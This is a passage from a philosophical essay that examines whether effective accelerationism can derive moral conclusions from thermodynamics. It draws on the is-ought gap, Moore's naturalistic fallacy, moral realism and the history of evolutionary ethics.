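Searle knew that the steps needed further premises, so he added some, for instance that Jones spoke under the conditions that make such words a promise. But he maintained, in a passage that Grünberg quotes, that these additions "were in no case moral or evaluative in nature". In his view, they were tautologies, plain facts and descriptions of how people use words.

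The standard reply concerns the move from step 2 to step 3, which depends on the rule that anyone who promises takes on an obligation. Searle regarded this rule as part of what the word "promise" means. In *The Promising Game*, the moral philosopher R. M. Hare (1964) replied that the rule belongs to an institution, much as the rules of baseball belong to baseball, and that only a person who accepts the rule has to accept the conclusion. For example, the duelling code obliged a gentleman who received a formal challenge to fight. A historian can accurately report that he ought to fight according to the code, but it does not follow that he really ought to.

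Searle had considered a similar objection, in which an anthropologist goes through the derivation and concludes only that, *according to these people*, Jones ought to pay. He replied that the steps can also be taken literally, as Jones himself takes them when he promises. Philosophers still disagree about who was right. Robert Martin, who offers his own diagnosis in *What Follows from 'I Promise ...'?*, thinks the main attacks on Searle were irrelevant, mistaken or otherwise defective. The duelling case suggests to followers of Hare that the rule needs endorsement from somewhere, but e/acc gains little even if Searle was right.

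 Every "ought" he derived comes from something a person did that other people recognise as an undertaking. Nobody has promised the universe anything.

### What the gap leaves open

Suppose an engineer learns that a dam will burst tonight. That fact alone does not logically imply anything about what she ought to do. If we add the premise that people ought to warn those whose lives are in danger, it follows that she ought to warn the people in the valley. A normative premise that connects a fact to a duty in this way is called a bridge premise. Hardly anyone would dispute this one, so in practice knowing that the dam will burst is enough to decide what to do. The is-ought gap therefore doesn't make facts irrelevant to ethics, and e/acc is entitled to use physics in a moral argument. But the fact in this case is a prediction, and the duty is to protect people from the predicted event.

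The gap also doesn't show that there are no moral truths. Russell's theorem belongs to a family of theorems that her book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023) proves together. Another is that, with similar exceptions, premises about the past don't entail conclusions about the future. A complete record of past sunrises doesn't logically guarantee a sunrise tomorrow. Nobody infers from this that statements about tomorrow are neither true nor false, and Pigden (2025), in a review of the book, argues that we have no more reason to infer it about moral statements. Pigden himself believes that every positive moral judgment is false, but he doesn't think the gap supports that view.

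Even if a supporter of e/acc offers a strong natural tendency only as evidence of what we should do, not as proof, the argument still needs a connection between the two. Smoke is evidence of fire because we have often found them together. For the probability of an outcome to be evidence of its goodness, probable outcomes would have to be good more often than improbable ones, and to check that, we would already need some way of telling which outcomes are good.

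### Verdon's two arguments

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, Verdon repeated the physical claim from the *Notes* and, a few minutes later, said that by the laws of physics the future is going to be "better and grander statistically". "Grander" might, at a stretch, refer to size. But "better" does not appear in Crooks's relation or England's equation, and Verdon introduced it without comment, just as the writers Hume criticized introduced "ought".

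Elsewhere in the interview he argued that because, according to physics, systems "will want to grow", we should maximize our "mutual information with the future". Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one thing by examining another, so he seems to be advising us to make sure that the future bears plenty of traces of us. This is a plain example of the is-ought gap, because the premise is a forecast, with "want" as a figure of speech, and the conclusion is a recommendation. A listener could accept the forecast and still be content for the future to bear no trace of her, without making a mistake in physics or logic.

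But Verdon also called the adaptive process "good" and worth continuing, which is an openly stated bridge premise. The argument is then that adaptation leads to growth, that adaptation is good and ought to continue, and that we therefore ought to do what keeps it going. Hume's objection to deriving an ought from an is does not apply here, because one of the premises already contains an ought. The remaining question is whether that premise is true.

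A defense of growth as good can easily become circular. Verdon described adaptation as the way a system assigns resources to whatever leads to its growth. If adaptation is good because it leads to growth, and growth is good because adaptation leads to it, we have learned nothing about why either is good. Verdon did offer one reason that isn't circular, which is that people cooperate far more when the system is growing than when it is shrinking and they have to decide how to divide its resources. This is a respectable argument that economists and historians can test. But it makes growth valuable as a means to cooperation, and it doesn't depend on entropy.

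### Three candidate bridges

The way to test a bridge premise is to look for a case in which the fact holds and the duty plainly doesn't.

The child deaths of earlier centuries count against the premise that *what is likely is good*, because they were likely and not good. The premise would also let e/acc's opponents make their preferred future good by making it likely. If the world's governments agreed on a strict limit to AI and looked certain to enforce it, the slower future would become the likely one, and by this premise the good one. Verdon told Fridman that he started the movement partly because pessimism about the future makes a bad future more likely. By this premise, pessimists could make that future good by persuading enough people to share their pessimism. Some supporters avoid these objections by redefining "ought" to mean something like "probable", but that turns step 6 back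 into a forecast.

Gratitude suggests a different premise, that what made us is good and so deserves to continue. Consider a woman whose parents met in a refugee camp. She owes her existence to a war and may be very glad to exist, but she has no reason to call the war good, let alone to prolong it. A supporter could answer that adaptation is different because it reliably produces valuable things, such as minds. But then the value lies in the minds, and we should keep the process going only as long as it produces them without destroying them.

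The most promising candidate is that *we want to persist*. This is another descriptive claim, so to derive a duty from it we must add that people ought to do what their wants require. But the officers of a secret police force may want it to persist, and they have no duty to do whatever that takes. The added premise is more plausible if we restrict it to aims worth having, and most people would agree that a long future for humanity is one. It then matters who "we" are, since a civilization can persist while most of the people in it do badly, or after machines have replaced them all. The aim of persisting also gives us reason to grow only when growth makes us safer.

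### Survival as the bridge

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows how much depends on that condition. Zhu and Zhu argue that waste heat will limit the growth of AI. Every computation gives off heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and fossil and nuclear fuels add heat that sunlight would not have brought. They warn that if the total exceeds what the planet can shed, ecosystems could collapse abruptly rather than gradually.

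They then ask whether people should halt the growth of computing, and answer with "an unequivocal no". They argue that the growth of complex systems is among the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe", and that stopping it would contradict the nature of life. The word "imperative" can mean a necessity or a command. If growth were a necessity, nobody could halt it and the question would be pointless, yet the paper compares four courses that civilization might take, including one in which people deliberately hold their energy use down. If "imperative" means a command, the paper has introduced an "ought" with no premise to support it. The argument also relies on the physical claim that open systems evolve to maximize the dissipation of energy, which is the kind of general principle that Perunov and colleagues took care not to assert.

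The paper contains a workable bridge premise, that civilization ought to survive, though Zhu and Zhu never present it as one. They write that shifting environments inevitably erase systems that stop adapting, and that a civilization that stays small may be unable to cope with a pandemic or an asteroid. These are reasons to grow for anyone who wants humanity to survive. But the same premise supports limits. The "accelerationist" course, one of the four, puts all the energy that AI saves into more AI and runs the planet as close as possible to its maximum heat output. Zhu and Zhu reject it because it leaves no margin for surprises, such as a large solar flare or an unforeseen feedback in the climate. They recommend reinvesting the savings only to the extent that the world's total heat output stays at or below its present level.

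If we ought to do whatever the universe favours, and it favours the greatest possible flow of energy, the paper should have endorsed the accelerationist course. It rejected that course out of concern for survival, and treated the physics as information about what threatens survival. The paper doesn't estimate how much heat the planet can safely shed, so it doesn't establish how much growth the premise allows. But it does show that someone can accept a sweeping version of e/acc's physics and still argue for a cap.

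### The exchange with Leahy

In February 2024, Verdon faced the is-ought objection in a three-hour debate with Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. ML Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) includes a chapter list with about ten minutes on "Is vs ought", after a longer discussion of growth and value.

A viewer of the debate published notes with a rough reconstruction of the exchange. Verdon asked how Leahy's values could be anything other than growth. Leahy answered that he liked puppies, happiness and friendship. Verdon asked why he liked friendship, and suggested that humans had evolved to like it. Leahy replied that Verdon was confusing "is" with "ought". The viewer, who leaned towards e/acc on practical questions, thought the charge was false and suspected Leahy of using a fashionable phrase to discredit his opponent. Several readers disagreed.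 One asked how Verdon could possibly *not* have been confusing the two. Another thought the charge was correct but said Leahy should have explained it during the debate so that the audience could see the mistake.

The viewer had a point, since "Evolution made you like friendship" is a descriptive claim about where a preference came from, and there is nothing wrong with making it. But Verdon made it in reply to Leahy, who had said that he valued friendship and not growth. To count against Leahy, the claim needs a further premise, perhaps that if we value one thing because it once served another, we should value the other thing instead. People like sweet food because sugar was a scarce source of energy for their ancestors, but it doesn't follow that they ought to choose whichever dish has the most calories. If Verdon was relying on a premise like that, Leahy's charge was fair, though Leahy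 would have done better to ask him to state the premise.

Another listener, who took detailed notes, reported that Verdon briefly conceded that he valued things other than growth and free energy for their own sake. This makes his position more reasonable, but it also makes his argument for acceleration harder to complete. He would need to explain how much weight growth should get when it conflicts with his other values, and thermodynamics does not determine that.

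## Whether "good" could be a physical quantity: the naturalistic fallacy

Someone who accepts that no "ought" follows from an "is" can still defend the step from forecast to duty by claiming that being good *is* capturing free energy, in the way that being water is being H2O. If that is true, showing that a larger civilization will capture more free energy also shows that it will be better. Verdon came close to this claim on Manifold, where he said that e/acc still aims to maximize good but is trying to "refine the definitions" and base them on physics instead of on human ideas of what is pleasant or painful.

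The is-ought gap can't rule out the claim that good is free energy captured, because the gap limits only what follows by logic, and this claim is about what goodness is. Pigden points out in *Naturalism* that hedgehogs are *Erinaceus europaeus* even though logic alone can't take us from one term to the other. The claim about goodness would be a bridge premise linking facts about energy to conclusions about value, so it should be judged on whether it is true.

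Philosophers call the supposed mistake of identifying "good" with a physical quantity the naturalistic fallacy. The phrase can be confusing because people also use it for Hume's is-ought problem and for the assumption that whatever is natural is good.

### Moore's open question

The term "naturalistic fallacy" comes from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). In its first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore compared "good" with "yellow". A physicist can tell us which vibrations of light make people see yellow, but those vibrations are not what we mean by the word, and nobody would have discovered them without first noticing that colours differ. Moore allowed that all good things might share some other property, and he thought ethics should try to find out which. The fallacy, for him, is to think that naming this other property defines "good".

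Moore's main argument tests whether "good" could mean the same as another word, such as "pleasant". If it did, asking whether a pleasant thing is good would be like asking whether an unmarried man is a bachelor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* points out that nobody who understands the words needs to ask the second question. But people who understand "good" and "pleasant" do wonder whether some pleasant thing, such as a drug, is good. Moore called such a question open and concluded that the two words differ in meaning.

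The e/acc version of the question is "This captures more free energy, but is it good?" An engineer who has measured the energy exactly can still ask this without being confused about either term. Even if the answer is yes, her question differs from asking whether what captures more free energy captures more free energy. Moore raised the same objection to Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher of evolution.

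Defining "good" as "captures free energy" would also make the claim useless as advice, because "capturing free energy is good" would then mean only that capturing free energy captures free energy. In *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, Prior argued that Moore had not disproved naturalism, the view that moral facts are just facts of other kinds, such as facts about pleasure or health. He thought Moore had shown that some naturalists are inconsistent, because they define "good" as "pleasant" and then present "pleasure is good" as an important truth. Verdon told Manifold that maximizing intelligence, knowledge and free energy capture "are all good things". If he means this as an important truth, he can't also mean it as a definition.

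Moore also noticed that such definitions make disagreement impossible. Verdon rejects hedonic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize pleasure and minimize suffering, which he says is popular among effective altruists. If he used "good" to mean "captures free energy" and they used it to mean "pleasant", they would be like two people arguing about a bank when one means a riverbank and the other a building. But he clearly thinks they are wrong, so he and they must share some sense of "good" that neither definition captures.

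Verdon could reply that he is proposing a new meaning for "good". Anyone may do that, but if e/acc redefines "good", we can still ask whether to pursue what is good in the new sense, just as a tenant can still ask whether she can afford a flat after a housing agency redefines "affordable" as four-fifths of the market rent.

### Frankena's charge, and water

William Frankena objected in *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939) that Moore assumes what he has to prove. Identifying goodness with pleasure is a mistake only if they are two different properties, so Moore can't call it a fallacy until he has shown that they are. According to Wikipedia's *Definist fallacy*, Frankena suggested the broader name "definist fallacy" for defining one property in terms of another. His objection applies equally to a critic of e/acc who alleges a naturalistic fallacy without further argument.

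A correct definition can leave a question open, so the open question that Moore can offer as proof does not show that "good" is indefinable. For example, a child who recognizes circles may sensibly ask whether a line that stays the same distance from one point is always a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* lists this problem, known as the paradox of analysis, among the objections to Moore. The paradox is that a definition seems to tell us something new only if we can doubt it.

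A more serious difficulty for Moore is that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, since children learn the first without knowing any chemistry. For an eighteenth-century chemist, it was an open question whether a compound of hydrogen and oxygen was water, and only experiments could show that it was. Pigden concludes that Moore's argument shows at most that "good" has no synonym in non-moral language. We could still discover that goodness is pleasure or some other natural property. *The Semantic Naturalist Fallacy* reports a consensus that Moore did not refute all kinds of naturalism, although philosophers often defend his argument as an objection to the kind that relies on the meanings of words.

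### Boyd's discovered definitions

Richard Boyd, a philosopher at Cornell University, was the best known of several naturalists who developed this idea in the 1980s. *How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd 1988) defends the view that moral statements are true or false, that their truth is largely independent of our opinions, and that ordinary moral reasoning, combined with science and everyday observation, is a fairly reliable way to gain moral knowledge. Boyd wanted to show that this view is as credible as the views about scientific knowledge that many of his colleagues already held, and did not claim to prove it.

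A theory like this has to explain how people can refer to a property they can't define. Boyd relied on a causal theory of reference. When the Romans said *aqua*, they referred to H2O, because H2O was the stuff they drank and washed in, and their dealings with it shaped how they used the word. On Boyd's account, "good" refers to whatever property guides our use of the word over the long run in a way that tends to make our beliefs about the good more accurate. We have to investigate to find out which property that is. A naturalist who thinks she has found it can agree with Moore that her candidate leaves an open question.

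Boyd identified goodness with a cluster of things rather than a single quantity. The cluster includes things that satisfy human needs, such as health, friendship, cooperation and the enjoyment of art, and whatever helps hold the cluster together, such as mutual respect. They form a cluster because each tends to support the others. Adams (2003), in *Anticonsequentialism and Transcendence*, notes that on Boyd's view ethical properties consist partly in their relations to one another, which makes it hard to reduce any of them to something simpler.

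E/acc could take the same route with a different candidate. That would suit Verdon, who compared accusing e/acc of not being centred enough on human beings to yelling at Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre of the universe. But Galileo had evidence for his claim, and e/acc would need evidence that goodness is identical to free energy capture. Chemists could establish that water is H2O because they could already recognize water as the clear liquid that falls as rain and fills lakes. Pigden argues that nobody could discover what goodness is without similarly knowing some effects by which to recognize it.

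The starting point for an account of goodness includes what nearly everyone calls good and the connection between calling something good and choosing it. If good is captured free energy, that should help explain why people call things good. It should also fit most of the clear cases and make sense of the word's role in decisions.

### Free energy capture as a candidate

Verdon's account of pleasure and pain begins to explain how "good" could refer to a physical quantity. He described them as biased, noisy estimates of how likely we are to persist. Physical pain is a sign that we may be about to die, and a breakup hurts because it lowers our chances of passing on our genes or ideas. Nothing alive can persist for long without free energy, so people talking about good and bad might have been tracking free energy without knowing it, as the Romans were tracking H2O when they talked about water.

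This may be roughly right about why animals feel pain, but it doesn't explain why we call things good. Natural selection shaped pain according to how it affected our ancestors' reproduction, which is different from the persistence of a civilization. Persistence also doesn't always go with energy use. A date palm seed from the ruins of Masada used hardly any energy for about 2,000 years and then sprouted. People also call things good that have little to do with persistence or energy use. When a nurse gives morphine to a man who will die by the weekend, his family think it good that the pain has stopped. If pain were only an estimate of his prospects, the nurse would have stopped the estimate without making anything better for him.

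Clear cases are a bigger problem for the theory. A wildfire that burns 20 tonnes of wood and litter on each of 1,000 hectares releases about 100 gigawatt-hours of heat, as much energy as a large hospital might use in two years. A supporter of e/acc can fairly reply that the fire wastes most of its free energy and captures very little. But an algal bloom does capture free energy. The algae use sunlight to make sugars and more algae, and they can cover a lake, poison the water and suffocate the fish. A larger bloom captures more energy, but people who live by the lake do not think it is better.

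The hospital uses a great deal of free energy and captures hardly any. A supporter can answer that it returns patients to work, and that some of them build power stations. On this view, a hospital is good in proportion to the energy its patients will go on to capture, which hardly anyone who thinks hospitals are good believes. It would mean that a hospital does well to mend a young engineer's leg, but wastes its resources when it replaces a retired teacher's hip and could improve by closing its hospice.

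Scientific discoveries sometimes change how we classify things. Biologists found that whales are not fish, and a supporter might say that we are wrong about the hospice in the same way. But biologists still counted herring and cod as fish, and they could explain why whales had misled people. If they had said that most fish were not fish and that some trees were, we would have concluded that they meant something else by the word.

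Counting only the free energy that a civilization captures and uses for its own upkeep and growth, which is closer to how Verdon describes the Kardashev scale, would rule out the fire and the bloom. But this narrower measure would give the same score to two dams that produce the same amount of electricity, even if paid workers built one and prisoners built the other, hundreds of whom died. A supporter could subtract the energy that the dead prisoners would have captured, but then the only thing wrong with working them to death would be the lost output. Free energy capture may be useful for comparing whole futures, but it is not what people have been calling "good". Boyd's cluster fits these cases much better, because hospitals serve human needs and forced labour violates them.

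Every naturalist faces the problem of connecting goodness with action. Boyd acknowledged that ordinary facts give us reasons only because of what we already want, so a perfectly rational being might recognize that something was good and not care. He answered, roughly, that normal human beings care about one another's needs, so facts about those needs usually move them. An e/acc supporter can't say the same about free energy. People want electricity for what they can do with it, and few would mind using half as much if their homes stayed just as warm and bright.

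### Moral Twin Earth

In *Troubles on moral twin earth* (1992) and several related papers, Horgan and Timmons argued against Boyd's account of how moral words refer. They adapted a story by Hilary Putnam about a planet just like ours, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is another compound, XYZ. People there use the word "water" to refer to XYZ, so if one of them says "water isn't H2O", she doesn't contradict us.

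On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "good" much as we do, to praise, to blame and to decide what to do. Suppose that our use of "right" is ultimately guided by which acts promote happiness, but theirs is guided by which acts obey certain rules, perhaps because they feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less. On the causal theory, their word then refers to a different property from ours. If we said that it is right to kill one person to save five, and they said that it isn't, both statements could be true. This seems wrong because, as Levy summarizes the argument in *Moore on Twin Earth*, the two peoples intuitively disagree. If they do, then "right" doesn't refer in the way that "water" does.

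The causal theory offers e/acc little help, as a thought experiment about another planet shows. The people there have always called things good according to how much free energy they capture, so they admire algal blooms and have no hospices. On the causal theory, their word "good" refers to free energy capture, but ours doesn't, because something else has guided our use of it. If the theory is true, then, e/acc is wrong to identify what we call good with free energy capture. If Horgan and Timmons are right and the theory is false, e/acc must explain in some other way how people could have been talking about free energy for thousands of years before anyone had the concept.

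Naturalists have several replies. Merli (2002), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, argues that Horgan and Timmons's story loses its intuitive force once we fill in the details they left out. He also proposes that most moral judgments report natural facts, but that the last "ought" before an action expresses an attitude about what to do. We and the twins could then both speak truly about our different properties and still be in conflict, just as two passengers can both describe a draughty carriage accurately while one tries to open the window and the other tries to shut it.

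This is a sensible reply, but it leaves the final decision outside the natural facts. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that the problem is general. Timothy Williamson maintained in his 2025 book that two such communities could each be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. Clarke-Doane agrees, and then imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows everything she ought to do, both in her own sense of "ought" and in the twins' sense. She still has to decide which sense to go by. An expert on language could tell her which property each word picks out, but not whether to kill the one to save the five. Clarke-Doane calls this a new open question.

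If he is right, no factual claim settles what to do, and e/acc is no worse off in this respect than utilitarianism. But then even a proof that goodness is free energy capture would not be enough to get from step 5 to step 6. People would still have to decide whether to act on it, and many would decide not to because of the hospice.

### Suffering and the variables of physics

On Manifold, Verdon said that some rationalists, members of a Berkeley-centred community that worries about AI risk, ask him why he is trying to maximize suffering. He responds by asking what suffering is, because "from a physics standpoint, it's not even an objective thing". He called this his issue with hedonic utilitarianism and said free energy capture is a better measure of progress because it can be derived from the equations of physics.

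Suffering is not a variable in physics, but that isn't evidence about whether it is real, because physicists leave out whatever they don't need for the problems they work on. For example, a physicist could in principle describe every molecule in a feverish child without using the word "measles", and the child would still have measles.

The word "objective" also has more than one sense. Pain is subjective in that it exists only when someone feels it. But whether a patient is in pain does not depend on anyone else's opinion, and a surgeon who assumes the patient feels nothing can be wrong. In that sense, the patient's pain is as objective as their blood pressure. Verdon himself treats pain as a signal of danger, which implies that the pain exists, even if the signal is noisy.

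Verdon would have a stronger argument if he said that suffering is hard to measure. Doctors often have to ask patients to rate their pain from zero to ten, and nobody has a reliable way to compare one patient's seven with another's, let alone with a shrimp's. (Verdon considers effective altruists' concern about shrimp farms a distraction.) This is a serious problem for adding up pleasure and pain across a population, but it is no reason to think that suffering doesn't matter, or that something easier to measure matters instead.

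If only the variables of physics counted, Verdon would also have to give up most of what he values. "Utility" and "progress" are not variables in physics, and neither is intelligence, which he called "the ultimate good". No equation identifies free energy as the measure of progress, and even calculating it requires some choices. Verdon described free energy as energy minus entropy, but these have different units, so physicists first multiply the entropy by a temperature. To calculate how much work a cup of coffee could do, they use the temperature of the room, so the answer changes if we move the cup outdoors.

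Someone must also decide what counts as capturing energy. Verdon's interviewer, the physicist Steve Hsu, explained the e/acc scale by imagining aliens who visit our part of the galaxy. They ignore sunlight that merely warms a planet's surface and look for processes that harness huge amounts of energy and "actually do non-trivial things". Verdon agreed with this description, which relies on a judgment of non-triviality that has no physical unit.

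Verdon does not consistently set suffering aside either. In the same interview he warned against causing "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future, and he argued for genetically engineering settlers for Mars because otherwise vast numbers of people might have to suffer and die there before a few adapted. His main complaint about maximizing pleasure is that it leads to slot machines, drugs and people lying contentedly in virtual-reality headsets. This is a good objection, and philosophers have long made similar ones, but it depends on our seeing that something is wrong with such a life, just as the objection to free energy capture depends on our seeing that something is right about a hospice. Physics can't supply either judgment, and a civilization could capture enormous amounts of free energy to keep the headsets running.

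## What the debates over evolutionary ethics showed

Attempts to find values in a natural trend predate e/acc. For more than a century, biologists and philosophers have argued over whether people can learn how to live from the course of evolution. The *Notes* treat evolution as a special case of their thermodynamic principle, and many of the arguments for and against e/acc closely resemble those in this older dispute.

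### Spencer and Moore

Herbert Spencer held that all things, including solar systems and societies, develop from the simple and uniform to the complex and varied. He built this theory on the physics of his day, and his definition of evolution included a "dissipation of motion". He extended the theory to human conduct in *The Data of Ethics* (1879), which has a chapter titled "The Physical View".

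Spencer's argument was roughly that conduct is the fitting of actions to ends, and that animals get better at it as they evolve, so they live longer and raise more young. People who live close together can go further by pursuing their ends without getting in one another's way and by helping one another. He considered this the most evolved conduct, and concluded that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as people become less warlike and more cooperative.

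Moore replied in *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of *Principia Ethica*. He granted that Spencer had tried to show that peaceful cooperation is more evolved, but could find no argument that it is therefore better. Cooperation may well be better, but that is a separate claim. Darwin's theory doesn't support that claim, because "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of those fittest to survive. If the Earth cooled, a species that we think far inferior might outlast us. Moore noted that people had taken the displacement of Native Americans as a case of "higher races" surviving lower ones, and remarked that "we" could kill them more easily than they could kill us.

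Moore also found that Spencer held the view inconsistently. Elsewhere in the book, Spencer wrote that more evolved conduct is better only if life contains more pleasure than pain. This suggests that pleasure is what matters and that evolution is at most a fallible guide to it. For example, if a small population with intensely happy lives enjoys more total pleasure than a vast one with lives barely worth living, someone who values only pleasure should prefer the small one. Spencer's test favours the vast one, because it has more life and still a surplus of pleasure. He shifted between quantity of life and pleasure much as the *Notes* shift between entropy, free energy and utility.

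In *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore rejected the idea that a course is the right one merely because evolution has taken it, but he did not think every appeal to evolution was fallacious. Someone may believe that evolution has on the whole brought improvement, or that more evolved things are usually better. But these are value judgments that we have to make before we can use evolution as a guide, and once we have made them we hardly need it. Moore also accepted that the theory can help us discover what is possible and how to achieve it, though he observed that enthusiasts for evolution rarely limited themselves to this modest use.

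Moore added that evolution, in Spencer's sense, is not a law of nature. Natural selection is a law because certain results follow whenever certain conditions hold. The development from simple organisms to human beings happened once, because conditions on Earth were suitable, and under other conditions the same law would lead to our extinction. Moore thought people revered this process because they mistook it for a law, and revered the laws of nature because they imagined this welcome process was one of them.

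An e/acc supporter can fairly answer that the second law of thermodynamics is a law and doesn't depend on local conditions. But the law guarantees that free energy runs down, and the growth of a civilization is at most a temporary episode in that process. Spencer learned something similar from the physicist John Tyndall. He had thought of equilibrium as the highest state of both society and the universe, until Tyndall told him that a universe in equilibrium would be dead. Spencer wrote to Tyndall in 1858 that this had staggered him.

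### Huxley's cosmic process

In 1893, ten years before Moore's book, the biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, attacked the "ethics of evolution" in his lecture "Evolution and Ethics". Seth responded the same year in *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, writing that the conclusion sounded almost like a recantation coming from Huxley.

Huxley agreed that our moral feelings had probably evolved. But our immoral feelings evolved too, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Learning where the feelings came from gives us no new reason to prefer one kind to the other. Similarly, he thought that if biologists one day explained how our sense of beauty evolved, nothing would look more or less beautiful.

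The point applies to e/acc almost unchanged. If the flow of energy through the Earth produced the engineer who builds a power station, it also produced the arsonist who burns it down. Both are living things that consume free energy, so their common origin cannot make one better than the other.

Huxley thought the word "fittest" had misled people because it suggests "best". Which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions, and if the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microscopic algae. Going further than Moore later would, he argued that success in the struggle for existence calls for self-assertion and trampling on competitors, while goodness calls for self-restraint and helping them. He concluded that social and ethical progress depend on combating the "cosmic process" at every step and making as many people as possible fit to survive.

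Stephen replied within months, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, that if human beings fought the cosmos, they might well lose. A deeper difficulty is that human beings are part of the cosmos. John Dewey, responding to Huxley's lecture in an essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*, argued that a gardener who keeps out weeds is using one part of nature to control another. Huxley had conceded in a note that the ethical process is, strictly speaking, part of evolution. His lecture includes the example of wolves, which can hunt in packs only because they don't attack one another during the chase, so restraint is sometimes an advantage in the struggle for existence.

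Huxley was right that a natural tendency toward an outcome is no reason to pursue it. But the tendency is no reason to oppose the outcome either, so a critic of e/acc who accepted step 5 could not conclude from that step that people ought to slow down.

### Waddington, Julian Huxley and Broad

The argument came back during the Second World War. *Nature* (1941) printed an article by the embryologist C. H. Waddington with comments from eight people, including the Bishop of Birmingham, the philosopher Susan Stebbing and the biologist Julian Huxley, T. H. Huxley's grandson. Waddington expanded the exchange into a book, *Science and Ethics*, in which he claimed that ethical judgments are of the same kind as scientific statements.

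Broad (1942), in *The Relations between Science and Ethics*, comments that the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad first made while chairing a debate on the subject, reduced the evolutionary part of Waddington's theory to four claims:

1. Relations between people have changed over history, and mostly in one direction.
2. These changes have one main cause.
3. That cause is people's ethical beliefs, feelings and practices.
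4. An ethical belief is correct if it tends to carry the change further in the same direction, or to stop it from veering off or going back.

Claims 1 to 3 belong to sociology and psychology. Only claim 4 is ethical, and Broad pointed out that it does not follow from the others, that no observation or experiment could support it, and that it is not remotely self-evident. The argument of the *Notes* has the same structure, with step 6 in the place of claim 4.

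Broad wrote "persistent and predominant direction of change" instead of "evolution" because "evolution" suggests change for the better. Replacing loaded words with neutral descriptions is also useful with e/acc, since "civilization ought to grow" sounds more convincing than "civilization ought to use more energy each year than it did the year before".

Broad also doubted that Waddington's standard could help anyone make a decision. If a man of modest means must choose between a pension for his old nurse and a better education for his gifted son, studying the main direction of social change throughout history will not help him. Waddington answered that every moral standard is hard to apply, and Broad replied that some are much harder than others. Free energy capture would be easier to apply here than Waddington's standard. It would favor the son, who will probably go on to command more energy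 than the nurse, but it would ignore what the man may owe her for bringing him up.

Waddington thought psychology supplied the missing support for claim 4. As Broad reconstructed the argument, children acquire moral feelings by learning which of their actions their parents welcome. We can infer that the function of these feelings is to let people live together, just as the function of the lungs is to supply the blood with air. History then shows more exactly that their function is to keep society developing in its usual direction. A moral belief is "false" if it fails to perform this function, much as an unhealthy lung fails to perform its own.

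This argument is cleverer than Spencer's, but a belief can be useful and still be false. For example, trade in a port may be unusually honest because the merchants believe, falsely, that the gods drown cheats. Broad did not criticise the reconstruction, except to warn that the word "function" might already contain a notion of purpose or even of value.

A reviewer in The Spectator (1942) objected that the standard was unreliable, because someone could announce at any time that the trend had turned and that lies now helped society to survive. This was plausible in November 1942, when Germany occupied much of Europe and some people had recently described fascism as the wave of the future. Waddington later explained that he was offering a criterion for judging beliefs about goodness, not a description of goodness itself. That helps against Moore's objection, but a criterion for choosing between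 moralities also needs a defence, and this criterion is still claim 4.

*Evolutionary Ethics in the Twentieth Century* (2010) quotes a comparison of Julian Huxley to Spencer, but Huxley was more careful about which evolutionary trend to follow. He counted a change as progress only if it led to a higher degree of organization and left room for further advance. He thought it was right to realise new possibilities in evolution, especially those that people value for their own sake.

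A philosophical lecture that shared the title of Waddington's book, *Science and Ethics*, challenged him to explain why we should follow that trend and not another. Many species have died out, and insects have kept the successful forms they developed long before people existed. Someone who calls the insects a dead end already prefers change to stability, and has picked the parts of evolution that fit this preference. The lecturer applied the point to the universe as well. If it began with an explosion and is now running down, we have no more reason to become more complex than to explode and then run down. He added that Marxists had drawn a very different morality from the same natural facts.

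The *Notes* are just as selective. Stars burning out and hurricanes dying down also dissipate free energy, yet the movement takes only growing civilizations as its model. Its supporters may have good reasons for that choice. Julian Huxley hinted at one when he mentioned what people value for its own sake, but he could not have learned what people value in this way from the direction of evolution.

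### Wilson's proposal and Kitcher's four projects

In the 1970s the Harvard biologist Edward O. Wilson suggested that the time had come for biologists to take over ethics from philosophers for a while. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* recounts that his proposal came with the rise of sociobiology, the study of the biological basis of social behaviour.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher replied in an essay of 1993 that this proposal runs together four projects:

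- explaining how people came to have moral ideas and feelings
- combining facts about human biology with moral principles we already accept, to reach new practical conclusions
- finding out what moral claims are, for example whether any of them are objectively true
- deriving new basic moral principles from biology

Biologists can explain behaviour or supply facts relevant to a moral decision without justifying a moral principle. Explaining why parents favour their own children does not show whether they should. If biologists discover that fish feel pain, they give a new reason for care to anglers who already think it wrong to cause needless pain, but the discovery does not establish that principle. Ayala (2009), in *What the Biological Sciences Can and Cannot Contribute to Ethics*, draws a related distinction between our capacity to judge actions right or wrong and the particular norms we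 accept. The capacity does not determine the norms, just as a child's evolved ability to learn a language does not determine which language she grows up speaking.

Wilson did attempt the last of the four projects in *On Human Nature* (1978), where he put forward the survival of the human gene pool as a cardinal value. It is hard to see why genes should matter apart from the people who carry them. Enough frozen embryos would preserve the gene pool well, but nobody would think this made it acceptable to neglect everyone else.

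Kitcher's list also helps sort Verdon's claims. His account of pain as a noisy estimate of our chances of persisting belongs to the first project, and his remark that suffering isn't objective belongs to the third. His claim that free energy capture is the right measure of progress belongs to the last, and would need further support even if his account of pain were correct.

Accepting these objections doesn't require hostility to biology, and Kitcher (2012) offers an evolutionary account of ethics himself. In his account, evolution inclined our ancestors to a form of social life with built-in difficulties, and human societies have tried different ways of dealing with them over tens of thousands of years. People worked out their ethics in response to these problems with one another. Kitcher doesn't present the direction of evolution as a goal.

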